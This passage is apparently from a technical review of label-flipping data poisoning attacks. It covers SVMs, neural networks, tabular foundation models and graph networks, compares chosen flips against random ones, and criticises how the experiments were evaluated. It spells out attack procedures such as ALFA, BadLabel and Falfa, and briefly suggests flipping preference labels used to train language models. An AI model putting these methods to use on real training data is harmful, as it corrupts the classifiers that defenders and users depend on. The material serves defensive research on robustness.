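An attacker who must commit to one set of wrong labels has a harder task. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes a variant of ALFA that adds mislabeled emails to the Enron spam dataset instead of changing existing labels. Adding 3% raised test error by only 2%, and the researchers concluded that controlling labels alone gives an attacker little power compared with controlling features too. But they tested the attack against a classifier with a data-filtering defense, and adding a mislabeled example is also weaker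 than flipping a label. A flip also removes a correct label, so it has about twice the effect on an averaging classifier.

### Turning the weights toward a target

Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, gave the attacker a target classifier with weight vector $w^*$. The attack looks for flips that make the victim's weights $w$ point as nearly as possible in the same direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

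$$U=\frac{w^\top w^*}{\|w\|\,\|w^*\|}.$$

This lets an attacker aim for particular mistakes, such as letting certain spam through. To lower accuracy in general, the attacker trains the target on the same data with every label reversed. For the linear classifiers in the paper, the resulting weight vector is exactly the negative of the clean one. Maximizing $U$ then means turning the boundary as far as possible from where it started. Alfa-tilt has the same goal, but it tries random hyperplanes, while Zhao and colleagues follow a gradient.

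Their method, projected gradient ascent, lets each label be partly flipped. If $z_i$ is the fraction for label $i$, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Fully flip the labels with the largest fractions, within the budget, and retrain the victim model.
2. Estimate how $U$ would change with each $z_i$, and move the fractions in the direction that raises it.
3. Clip every fraction to between 0 and 1, and shrink them if their sum exceeds the budget.

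The estimate in the second step uses the fact that $w$ is a sum of training examples, each with a weight $\alpha_i$. Holding those weights fixed gives

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial z_i}\approx-\frac{2\alpha_iy_i}{\|w\|}\,x_i^\top\!\left(\frac{w^*}{\|w^*\|}-U\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right).$$

The bracketed term is the direction in which $w$ has to turn. Flipping an example's label helps if the example currently pulls $w$ the other way, and helps more if the example has a large weight. The alfa-cr attack also calculates how the example weights would change, which takes more computation but makes its gradient more accurate.

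The formula has two weaknesses. Like alfa-cr, the attack can't detect any benefit from flipping examples outside an SVM's margin until the boundary moves. The gradient is also zero for every label when the attacker starts from correct labels and wants to reverse the classifier, because $U=-1$ and the two terms in the bracket cancel. The attack therefore has to start from random fractions. Zhao and colleagues ran it 50 times for each result and kept the best attack.

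They compared their gradient attack with ALFA and with random flips on linear SVMs. For the random baseline they also kept the most damaging of 50 draws, which would be about 2.2 standard deviations worse than the average draw if errors were normally distributed. The gradient attack did significantly more damage than either, so its advantage over average random flips must be even larger. But they give figures for only one dataset, W8a (10,000 examples, 300 features), where flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy from 90% to 30%.

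That accuracy was measured on the training set, which can exaggerate the damage. A model that learned every flipped label would be wrong on 30% of the training examples even if it made no mistakes on new data. But this model was wrong on 70% of them. Even if it misclassified every flipped example, it must also have misclassified at least 40 of every 70 unflipped ones, or 57%, so its predictions had largely reversed. This is consistent with the worked example, in which an averaging classifier with a clean error of 10% and unlimited data reverses once an attacker flips about 25% of the labels.

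### When the attacker doesn't know the model

An attacker who has the training data but doesn't know the victim model can choose flips on a stand-in model. Zhao and colleagues tested five stand-ins against eight victims on three datasets: Australian (690 examples, 14 features), Spambase (4,601 and 57) and Skin (5,000 and 3). The stand-ins were a linear SVM, logistic regression, a least-squares SVM (which replaces the hinge loss with a squared one) and SVMs with polynomial and RBF kernels. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels. Averaged over the three datasets, the victims' accuracies in percent were:

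| Flips chosen on | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Least-squares SVM | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbors | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 47 | 54 | 49 | 61 | 54 | 69 | 70 | 43 |
| Logistic regression | 55 | 53 | 51 | 61 | 65 | 69 | 70 | 41 |
| Least-squares SVM | 51 | 52 | 42 | 59 | 59 | 67 | 69 | 38 |
| Polynomial SVM | 77 | 67 | 66 | 60 | 68 | 67 | 72 | 50 |
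| RBF SVM | 86 | 83 | 80 | 81 | 49 | 70 | 70 | 61 |

Flips chosen on one linear model work well against the others. Logistic regression, for instance, had 53% accuracy after flips chosen on it and 52% to 54% after flips chosen on the other linear models. Flips chosen on the RBF machine did far less damage to linear models. On Skin, they lowered that machine's accuracy to 38% but left a linear SVM at 94%.

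Zhao and colleagues list neither clean accuracies nor results for random flips, so the table does not directly show how much of the damage carries over from one model to another. The linear SVM's results do allow a rough lower bound. Its accuracy was still 82% on Australian and 83% on Spambase after the flips chosen on the RBF machine, and its clean accuracy was presumably at least that high. Flips chosen for the SVM itself would then have lowered its accuracy by at least 42 points on Australian and 38 on Spambase. Flips chosen on the other two linear models did at least 64% as much damage on Australian and 76% as much on Spambase. On Skin, they did more damage on average than the flips chosen for the SVM. The share of the gap between chosen and random flips that carries over would be somewhat smaller, because random flips also do some harm.

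Nonlinear stand-ins gave poor results for more than one reason. On Spambase, flips chosen for the polynomial machine left it with 76% accuracy, while flips chosen for the linear SVM cut the polynomial machine's accuracy to 62%. The attack on the polynomial machine was therefore weak even before transfer. The RBF machine's flips, by contrast, transferred poorly. They cut its own accuracy on Spambase to 54% but left the linear and polynomial machines above 80%, because a boundary that can bend locally has weak spots that a straight boundary doesn't share.

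The columns for decision trees and nearest neighbors are probably almost useless for comparing chosen flips with random ones. If Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on the training set here too, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example would return each training example's own label. It would be right about exactly the 70% of examples whose labels were not flipped, whether the flips were chosen or random. Nearest-neighbor accuracy is between 69% and 71% in 14 of the 15 tests. Decision trees, which can also memorize most of their training data, stay between 62% and 76%.

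Naive Bayes was, on average, the classifier most vulnerable to flips chosen using linear stand-ins, although the attacker never optimized against it. It typically describes each class using the average and spread of each feature, so it resembles the averaging classifier, which is unusually sensitive to extreme examples.

An attacker can thus keep most of the advantage over random flips without the exact model, as long as the stand-in is linear. But these attackers had the victim's entire training set and a very large flip budget. The transfer tests do not cover smaller budgets or attackers with only similar data.

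### Malware in PDF files

Demontis, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, compared random and alfa-tilt flips on a dataset of around 12,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files. Its 736 features count calls to particular JavaScript functions. They flipped up to half of the training labels. They averaged results over five random splits, with 60% of the files for training and 40% for testing.

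Demontis and colleagues show accuracy only as curves and state no error rates for either kind of flip, so this comparison gives no usable value for the damage gap. It should otherwise be a good test. The training set has about 10,200 files, or 14 per feature, so an averaging classifier would lose little from random flips at moderate budgets. About 71% of the files are malicious, so a classifier that labels every file malicious would have 29% error, and this is the baseline for a useless classifier instead of 50%.

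They give numbers only for a two-dimensional illustration with 60 training and 40 test points. After alfa-tilt flipped 18 training labels (30%), a plain SVM's test error rose from 3% to 60%. The error of an SVM with the 2011 kernel correction rose from 5% to 48%, that of a least-squares SVM from 3% to 38%, and that of their own infinity-norm SVM from 3% to 15%. Each misclassified test point adds 2.5 percentage points of error, so only the large differences are informative. This test doesn't include random flips for comparison either.

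The infinity-norm SVM penalizes the largest weight on any training example, so it spreads the weights more evenly. The kernel correction also spreads the weights, but it still makes every example pull the classifier toward its recorded label. The infinity-norm SVM can give an example a weight of either sign, so a mislabeled example may still pull the classifier toward its correct label. Demontis and colleagues report that the infinity-norm SVM also had the highest accuracy on the PDF files under alfa-tilt. But if they chose the flips against the plain SVM and reused them on the other SVMs, they tested the defenses only on transferred attacks, and flips chosen against the defenses themselves could do more harm.

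### Recent figures for random flips

Khan and Abusaqer provide current numbers for the random side of the comparison. They trained three classifiers on 8,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with all ten classes, and tested on 2,000 others. They drew the flipped examples uniformly at random, so their results include no chosen flips. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy | Loss at 5% flips | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% |
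|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Random flips did noticeable damage to the linear models even with ten training images per feature. Attributing the entire loss from chosen flips to the attacker's choice would therefore overstate the gap between chosen and random flips by 5 to 7 points at a 20% budget. Some of the damage from random flips may come from the models' settings. The linear SVM had only 84% accuracy on clean MNIST data, 6 points below logistic regression on the same images, which suggests it was already overfitting. A stronger complexity penalty might have made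 it more accurate and less sensitive to wrong labels.

The random forest lost less than a point in every test. It combines the votes of 100 decision trees, each usually trained on a different random sample of the data, so scattered wrong labels mislead different trees in different places. An attacker could concentrate the flips in one region, where they would mislead many trees at once. A small loss under random flips therefore doesn't show that the gap in damage between chosen and random flips is small for forests. Khan and Abusaqer cite Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar, who tested both random and distance-based flips on several classical models, including random forests.

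## Neural networks on images, tables and text

Like random forests, neural networks are flexible models that tolerate random flips well. A neural network passes an example's features through several layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained one on MNIST digits after changing 40% of the labels to random wrong ones. At its best point in training, it still classified 97.5% of test images correctly. Random flips spread the wrong labels over nine other digits, so among images of a 7, the label 7 is still more than 13 times as common as any other.

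Finding label flips that do more damage than random ones is harder for networks than for SVMs, mainly because retraining takes so much computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and each could take any of nine wrong labels, so a greedy search would have to train 450,000 networks just to choose the first flip. Some of the attacks on SVMs avoided this work by calculating how the solution would respond to a small change in one label. The same kind of estimate is unreliable for networks, according to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Retraining may also end at a different solution from the one the attacker studied.

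The same paper lists two rules of thumb for choosing among several wrong labels. For a multi-class SVM, the attacker picks the wrong class with the highest score, and for a network, the class that would produce the largest training loss. These rules lead to nearly opposite choices. If a 7 looks a little like a 1, the first rule relabels it as a 1, and the second relabels it as whichever digit it resembles least. A model can easily fit the first kind of wrong label, but the second has a larger effect on the model's weights.

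### Mislabeled copies and altered images

The experiments in that 2022 paper used all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a budget of 3%. One attack added mislabeled images to the training set. Another, called TGDA, left the labels correct and altered the added images instead. It used a second network to generate them, and adjusted that network step by step to raise the victim's loss on validation data, taking the victim's retraining into account. The losses are in percentage points of test accuracy:

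| Victim model | Clean accuracy | Loss from wrong labels | Loss from altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

The wrong labels had almost no effect on the networks. Both test sets contain 10,000 images, so a loss of 0.01 percentage points means one more misclassified image. Altered images did far more harm, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, lost more accuracy than one might expect from 3% extra data.

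The researchers tested only one kind of label flip, changing every label $y$ to $10-y$. This flip is neither random nor chosen for its harm, so the results don't show how much more damage chosen flips do than random ones. Taken literally, the rule also leaves a 5 unchanged and turns a 0 into a 10, which isn't a digit. Adding mislabeled copies is also a weaker attack than flipping labels.

In a further test, the attacker added as many mislabeled images as there were originals, and the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy. The wrong labels almost certainly didn't follow the same fixed rule. If every image appeared once with its correct label and once with the wrong label set by the rule, the network couldn't tell which was right, and its accuracy would be near 50%. The small losses would make sense if the wrong labels were spread across all nine other classes, because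 each correct label would be about nine times as common as any single wrong one. The test is therefore best read as further evidence about random flips.

### BadLabel: flipping to the least plausible class

Zhang and colleagues designed BadLabel as a hard test for training methods that claim to tolerate wrong labels. It avoids the cost of retraining by observing a single network as it learns from the correct labels. For each image $i$ and class $j$, the attack keeps a score $z(i,j)$, which starts at 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. After each epoch $t$ it updates the score by

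$$z_{t+1}(i,j)=z_t(i,j)-\alpha\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial Y_{ij}}=z_t(i,j)+\alpha\ln p_t(i,j),$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise, $p_t(i,j)$ is the probability the network gives to class $j$, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The second form follows because the network trains on cross-entropy loss, $\ell=-\sum_j Y_{ij}\ln p_t(i,j)$.

After 120 epochs, the attack ranks the images by their lowest score and flips labels from the bottom up, giving each image its lowest-scoring class. Suppose the network gives one photograph of a truck a one-in-a-million chance of being a frog, and another a one-in-a-hundred chance. Each epoch takes 1.38 off the first photograph's frog score and 0.46 off the second's. The attack therefore flips the first one earlier, and labels it a frog. (The attack also rescales the scores after every epoch, which this example ignores.)

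BadLabel thus resembles furthest-first, but it handles many classes and uses scores that cover all of training. It never retrains on the labels it has flipped, so it cannot test whether another combination of flips would do more damage. On a synthetic problem with three classes, it flipped clusters of examples far from the class boundaries.

The main experiments trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared BadLabel with three other kinds of wrong labels. Symmetric noise changes randomly drawn labels to random wrong classes, so it serves as the random baseline. Asymmetric noise usually moves labels to one similar class, such as truck to automobile. Feature-dependent noise mostly affects images that are easily mistaken for another class. Each cell in the table gives the test accuracy at the best epoch, then the average over the last ten epochs.

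| Flips, ordinary training | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 85.2 / 82.6 | 79.9 / 64.8 | 69.8 / 41.4 | 43.0 / 17.2 |
| Asymmetric | 88.0 / 87.3 | 85.2 / 77.0 | – | – |
| Feature-dependent | 85.4 / 85.2 | 78.9 / 74.1 | 69.0 / 52.2 | 55.3 / 28.0 |
| BadLabel | 76.8 / 75.3 | 58.8 / 55.7 | 39.6 / 35.7 | 17.8 / 13.4 |
| Damage gap, BadLabel over symmetric | 8.4 / 7.2 | 21.1 / 9.1 | 30.2 / 5.8 | 25.2 / 3.8 |

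The gap in damage between chosen and random flips depends on when training stops. With 60% of labels flipped, it is 30 points at the best epoch but less than 6 at the end of training. Networks normally learn the correct labels first and memorize scattered wrong ones later, so stopping early prevents most of the harm from random flips. Zhang and colleagues found that under BadLabel the network fits the wrong labels before the correct ones. Stopping early then gains only 1 to 4 points.

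By the end of training, the test error under either kind of flip is within 7 points of the share of wrong labels, apparently for two different reasons. BadLabel gives similar images the same wrong label, and the network learns this as a rule that it also applies to test images. If it learned the attacker's labeling perfectly, it would misclassify the same share of test images as the attacker mislabeled in training. Random flips follow no rule, but a network that has memorized them tends to copy each one to test images that look similar. A classifier that copied the label of the most similar training image would be wrong about equally often under both kinds of flips, apart from its ordinary mistakes.

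The budget ratio changes with the stopping point too. By interpolation between the rates in the table, 20% BadLabel flips do as much damage as about 46% symmetric flips at the best epoch, a ratio of 2.3. At the end of training, they match about 28%, a ratio of 1.4. A defender would probably see a ratio between these two, because the best-epoch figures use test accuracy to pick the epoch, and that requires correct labels, which a defender may not have.

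### Is symmetric noise a fair baseline?

The comparison uses the same network, data and flip rates throughout, and the gaps are too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues repeated each BadLabel experiment five times, and the standard deviation for ordinary training was at most 1.5 points. They give no standard deviations for the other kinds of noise.

The weakness of this comparison is that BadLabel selects both the images and their wrong classes, while in symmetric noise both are random. When many labels are flipped, the choice of class could account for most of the difference. Suppose 60% of the truck images are picked at random and relabelled. If the new labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, "truck" still has 40% of the labels and every other class has less than 7%. If the new labels are all "frog", they outnumber the correct ones by three to two, and a network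 that learns the most common label will classify most trucks as frogs, even though the images were picked at random. The gaps at 60% and 80% therefore show little about which examples do the most damage when flipped.

With 20% or 40% of labels flipped, most labels in the whole training set are still correct, but that may not be true in every class, because BadLabel ranks all images together and may flip a larger share of one class than of another. The missing control would flip as many labels in each class as BadLabel does, and to the wrong classes it tends to assign, but would choose the images at random.

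Asymmetric noise isn't such a control, because it favors plausible wrong classes over implausible ones. It may also flip fewer labels than its nominal rate suggests. The usual recipe for CIFAR-10 changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so a nominal rate of 40% flips about 20% of all labels. If Zhang and colleagues followed that recipe, the smaller number of flips would help explain why asymmetric noise did less harm than symmetric noise in their tests.

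The gap at a 20% budget also varies with the dataset. Over the last ten epochs, it was 11.8 points on MNIST and 4.9 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Feature-dependent flips on CIFAR-100 did less harm than random ones, with accuracy at 69.9% under feature-dependent flips and 61.2% under random ones.

The attacker doesn't seem to need the exact victim model to choose the flips. A 40-layer DenseNet, whose layers are connected differently, was about as vulnerable as the residual network, apparently to flips chosen on that network. After full training, the gap between chosen and random flips was 9.4 points at a 20% budget and 19.7 at 40%. The gap at 40% is twice the residual network's, mainly because random flips harmed the DenseNet less by the end of training.

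### Training methods built for wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested eleven methods designed to learn from noisy labels. Many rely on the loss of each training example. DivideMix, for instance, sorts the examples into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, trusts the labels of the first and discards those of the second, although it still learns from the images. Co-teaching trains two networks and lets each choose apparently clean examples for the other. RoG fits a separate statistical model to the features a trained network has learned. The table gives accuracy over the last ten epochs on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels flipped:

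| Training method | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Feature-dependent | BadLabel | Damage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.8% | 77.0% | 74.1% | 55.7% | 9.1 |
| RoG | 74.8% | 81.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 10.6 |
| Co-teaching | 84.7% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 55.5% | 29.1 |
| SOP | 95.5% | 93.3% | 82.9% | 61.9% | 33.6 |
| DivideMix | 94.7% | 93.5% | 82.9% | 57.7% | 37.1 |
| ProMix | 96.9% | 96.0% | 91.0% | 44.1% | 52.8 |

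Most of the methods widened the gap, because they repaired the damage from random flips but little of the damage from BadLabel. ProMix had the highest accuracy under symmetric noise and the lowest under BadLabel. Sorting by loss fails because the network learns BadLabel's wrong labels early, so their losses are much like those of correct labels. With 80% BadLabel flips, DivideMix ended at 6.1% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing. Deliberately choosing which labels to flip seems to matter more here than the number of errors, since DivideMix kept 92.6% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabeled about 40% of the images.

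With 20% of labels flipped, some of the same methods nearly closed the gap. ProMix ended at 94.6% accuracy under BadLabel and 97.3% under symmetric noise, and RoG's gap was 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100, RoG did better under BadLabel flips (70.6%) than under random ones (66.7%). Ordinary training did almost 5 points worse under BadLabel than under random flips on that dataset, so flips that harm one training method can be relatively harmless to another.

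Robust DivideMix is Zhang and colleagues' defense. After a few epochs, it slightly changes every training label in the direction that raises the loss. BadLabel's wrong labels respond more strongly to this change than correct ones, so the defense can select a small group of mostly clean examples. It trains on that group and treats the remaining images as unlabeled. With 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy was 86.0% under BadLabel and 94.7% under symmetric noise, a gap of 8.8 points.

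That result overstates how well the defense works, because the researchers set the size of the nudge separately for each BadLabel rate. With 40% flips, their chosen setting gave 86.7% accuracy at the best epoch, while the setting they used for ordinary noise gave 70.3%. With 60% flips, the accuracies were 76.5% and 45.3%. A defender would have to guess both that an attack had happened and how many labels it had changed. The attacker also never adapted the flips to this defense.

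### Small networks on tables

Chang and colleagues developed the Falfa attack for tabular data. It starts with random flips within the budget, retrains the network on them, picks a better set, and repeats until the labels stop changing. Like ALFA, it looks for labels that the retrained classifier fits well and the original one fits badly.

Cross-entropy makes this search simple. In a two-class problem, let $p$ be the probability the network gives to class 1, and let the example's margin $m$ be $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ if its correct class is 1 and the negative of this if its correct class is 0. With both networks held fixed, flipping the label changes the attacker's objective by

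$$m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{original}}.$$

To make the attacker's objective as low as possible, Falfa flips the labels of the examples whose margins have fallen most. Chang and colleagues solve this step as a linear program, but when every flip counts equally toward the limit, it again only requires sorting the examples. One sign in their printed algorithm is reversed, which would remove the limit on flips, but the text of the paper has it right. Falfa needed about two rounds on average and ALFA more than five. On the slowest dataset, Falfa took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406.

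The rule may fail if the network memorizes the random flips that Falfa starts with. Those examples will then show the largest falls in margin, so the attack won't replace them. The attack therefore depends on a victim network that doesn't fit every wrong label, which may become a problem with large image networks trained for a long time.

On the ten tables in the paper, this doesn't seem to have happened, because Falfa did much more damage than random flips. The victim had two hidden layers of 128 units each, the training sets had between 455 and 1,600 rows, and the flip budget was 10%. Losses are in percentage points of test accuracy, averaged over five runs:

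| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Loss, random flips | Loss, Falfa | Damage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 100.0% | 1.4 | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| HTRU2 | 92.6% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Phoneme | 85.6% | 3.5 | 11.6 | 8.1 |
| Australian | 81.9% | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Abalone | 76.5% | 0.8 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.0% | 2.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Ringnorm | 97.8% | 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| CMC | 77.5% | −0.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
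| Texture | 99.8% | 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Yeast | 65.8% | −0.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The average gap is 6.6 points. The gap on Yeast may be noise, since Falfa's loss varied by 4.6 points (one standard deviation) between runs. On CMC, 77% of the rows belong to one class, so the model was hardly better than always guessing that class even before the attack, and random flips could do little further damage.

This is the fairest random baseline among the network experiments. Both kinds of flips had the same budget and, as far as the paper shows, the same victim model. With only two classes, they can't differ in which wrong label they assign, and the attack doesn't use the test data to choose flips. There were only five random draws, but the standard deviation of the random losses was below 3 points on every dataset and usually below 1. The clean accuracies are a little less precise, because they average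 over all the classifiers in the study.

A defender who watches training accuracy would also notice random flips more easily than chosen ones. Random flips lowered training and test accuracy at similar rates. On Yeast, accuracy on the poisoned training labels rose as the budget for chosen flips grew. Chang and colleagues suggest that once test accuracy is near chance, the attack can improve its objective only by making the flipped labels easier to fit.

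### Foundation models and text

A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on many tables. The user gives it labeled rows, called the context, and an unlabeled row, and the model predicts the missing label without changing its weights. Flipping labels in the context can therefore cause errors without any retraining.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tests two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on detecting attacks in network traffic. Each context had 2,000 rows, half of them malicious, and the researchers relabeled some of the malicious rows as benign. They report averages over five trials:

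| Model and dataset | Accuracy at a 20% budget | Approximate loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5, CIC-IDS2017 | 98.9% | 0.9 |
| TabICL, CIC-IDS2017 | 88.2% | 11.5 |
| TabPFN-2.5, N-BaIoT | 99.6% | 0.3 |
| TabICL, N-BaIoT | 86.9% | 13.1 |

The losses are approximate because the clean accuracies come from a different experiment in the study, one that used randomly sampled, correctly labeled contexts. At a 10% budget on CIC-IDS2017, both models still had accuracies above 99%.

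The study didn't test uniformly random flips, so these losses don't show how much more damage chosen flips do. The attacker chose which class to flip, but the paper describes no rule for choosing the most harmful rows within it. If the 20% refers to the whole context, the attacker relabeled 400 of the 1,000 malicious rows, leaving 1,400 rows marked benign and 600 marked malicious. TabICL may simply have started to favor the more common label. The study's third model, a set of decision trees called XGBoost, was trained on correct labels, so its steady accuracy doesn't show that it would withstand flips any better.

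TabICL's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points over the five trials on CIC-IDS2017. Some of this variation must come from differences in the sampled contexts and test sets. But if most of it came from which rows were flipped, and the results were normally distributed, an attacker who tried ten random sets of flips could expect the most damaging set to lower accuracy by about 11 points more than the average set.

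Such a search would take little compute, because these models don't need retraining after each flip, which is the main obstacle to attacking other networks. The attacker only has to run the model again with one label changed. Trying every single flip in a context of 2,000 rows takes 2,000 runs, so the greedy attack used on linear classifiers becomes practical again. The study did not include such a search, so TabPFN-2.5's small losses may be due more to the choice of flips than to the model's robustness.

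For text, the film-review tests by Bal and colleagues don't show how much more damage an attacker does by choosing flips. Preference labels, which developers use to train language models, would suit a direct comparison. Each label records which of two answers a person preferred, so a flip can only swap them. Any gap between random and chosen flips would therefore come only from the choice of examples. BadLabel's results on images can't isolate that effect.

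### Are networks harder to attack than SVMs?

At a 10% budget, the gap in networks looks similar to the gap in SVMs. Falfa's average gap of 6.6 points falls within the range from the 2015 synthetic SVM tests, where the best attack beat the worst of ten random draws by 1.8 to 15.9 points. At 20%, networks seem less vulnerable than SVMs. BadLabel's gap was about 5 to 12 points on the three image datasets, while designed attacks on tuned SVMs had gaps of around 20 points on at least some real datasets.

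Chang and colleagues' results give one reason to doubt that the model makes the difference. On the same ten tables, ALFA's flips, chosen on an RBF SVM, caused an average loss of 7.4 points, almost the same as Falfa's 7.6. If ALFA's losses were measured on the SVM, the two models were about equally vulnerable at this budget. If they were measured on the network, flips chosen on an SVM worked almost as well as flips chosen on the network itself. Neither case suggests that a small network is much safer.

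Training-set size could explain part of the difference on images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, a hundred times as many examples as the tuned SVMs were trained on. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that two older attacks that alter features weakened as the MNIST training set grew, although the poisoned share stayed at 3%. But in the 2012 SVM experiments, ALFA's advantage over random flips usually grew with the training set. No experiment has measured how the gap between chosen and random flips changes from a few hundred training examples to tens of thousands with the same attack and model.

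The gap for networks is most likely small because the search for harmful flips is weak. BadLabel ranks flips once, using a network trained only on correct labels. Against SVMs, simple rules of this kind hardly reached 30% error at a 20% budget, well short of the designed attacks. If researchers had tested only furthest-first on SVMs, the gap there would have looked much smaller too. The altered images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.5 points with only 3% extra data, so networks can evidently lose more accuracy than the share of bad data when the attacker takes retraining into account. An attacker who can change only labels has less freedom, however.

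The models may still differ in how they respond to flips. A few well-placed wrong labels can rotate a linear boundary and change predictions far from the flipped examples. A network can fit a cluster of wrong labels locally without changing its other predictions, which would explain why BadLabel's damage stayed close to the flip budget. The attack itself could also explain this, since BadLabel doesn't search for flips that change predictions elsewhere. A certificate could settle the question, but a first test that needs much less compute would be to run ALFA and random flips on an SVM, and Falfa and random flips on a network, using the same ten tables at budgets of 10% and 20%.

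## Graph neural networks and exact worst cases

Researchers have computed the exact worst case of label flipping for some very wide neural networks. Most of these are graph networks, which classify linked items called nodes. In Cora-ML, a common test dataset, the nodes are 2,810 scientific papers, the links are citations, and each paper belongs to one of seven subjects. A graph network mixes each paper's features with those of the papers linked to it, usually in two rounds, so a prediction draws on papers up to two citations away. The network trains on the labels of only 140 papers, about 20 per subject, and then predicts the rest, so one wrong label can affect its predictions for hundreds of papers.

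Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, measured the effect of a single label flip by trying every possible one. They used a subset of Cora-ML with 93 papers in three classes and 19 training labels. The worst flip lowered a standard graph network's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%, averaged over ten splits of the data. They don't report the average over all flips, which would have shown how much damage a random flip does.

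In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019), attacks did less damage to models with more labeled nodes on all the datasets tested, because correct labels elsewhere in the graph can make up for a few wrong ones.

### Six faults in earlier tests

Only a few studies have attacked the labels of graph networks, and *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) still calls the subject underexplored. Lingam and colleagues found six faults in how the earlier ones measured damage:

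1. The validation set was larger than the training set, with 500 labels against 140 on Cora-ML. A real defender would train on the extra labels.
2. The studies didn't report how much results varied between random splits of the data, although graph networks are very sensitive to the split.
3. They attacked only ordinary networks, and none designed to cope with wrong labels.
4. They drew equally many labels from each class, although the real classes differ in size.
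5. They left the victim's settings at defaults that suit correct labels.
6. They kept all the validation labels correct.

The fourth and fifth faults exaggerate the gap between chosen and random flips, because they mostly help the optimized attacks. Drawing labels at random from the whole graph shifted the results of those attacks by up to 17 points in the defender's favor, and changed the results of random flips less. Trying 20 settings for the victim network also recovered much of the lost accuracy. Once the defender tuned the network, one of these attacks, the supposed state of the art from Liu, Huang and Yi's *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, did no more damage than random flips at budgets of 5% and 15%.

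The sixth fault works in the opposite direction. Every attack did more damage when the attacker could also flip validation labels, because the defender no longer had correct labels for tuning. But a defender with a clean validation set could train on that and ignore the training labels. A graph network trained on only 140 clean validation labels from Cora-ML reached 85.3% accuracy.

The corrected protocol uses training and validation sets of equal size, drawn at random and both open to attack. The defender tunes the network, and results are averaged over ten splits. For LAFAK, an attack from 2020, the corrections reduced the measured damage on Cora-ML by an average of about 9 points across models. An earlier workshop version, *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023), reports differences of up to 19.4 points on the same dataset.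 On two other datasets, Citeseer and Pubmed, however, LAFAK did more damage at some budgets under the corrected protocol.

### Cora-ML under both protocols

Lingam and colleagues also designed two attacks. The linear attack replaces the victim model with a linear graph network fitted by least squares. Each test score is then a weighted sum of the training labels, so a flip changes the total score of the correct classes by a fixed amount, regardless of which other labels are flipped. Once the attacker has chosen a wrong class for each label, the best flips are the ones that lower this total most. The strongest version flips labels only between two common classes.

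The meta attack works on the victim itself. It follows 15 steps of training and uses gradients to calculate how the final loss depends on each label. The table gives test accuracy on Cora-ML for both attacks and LAFAK:

| Labels flipped | Random, old protocol | LAFAK, old | LAFAK, corrected | Linear, old | Linear, corrected | Meta, old | Meta, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.0% | 66.4% | 76.4% | 66.8% | 76.6% | 61.8% | 79.8% |
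| 10% | 78.8% | 67.3% | 74.0% | 60.8% | 69.5% | 59.5% | 73.4% |
| 15% | 76.2% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 53.9% | 59.8% | 58.3% | 65.8% |
| 20% | 74.2% | 55.9% | 63.5% | 49.1% | 55.6% | 50.3% | 61.6% |

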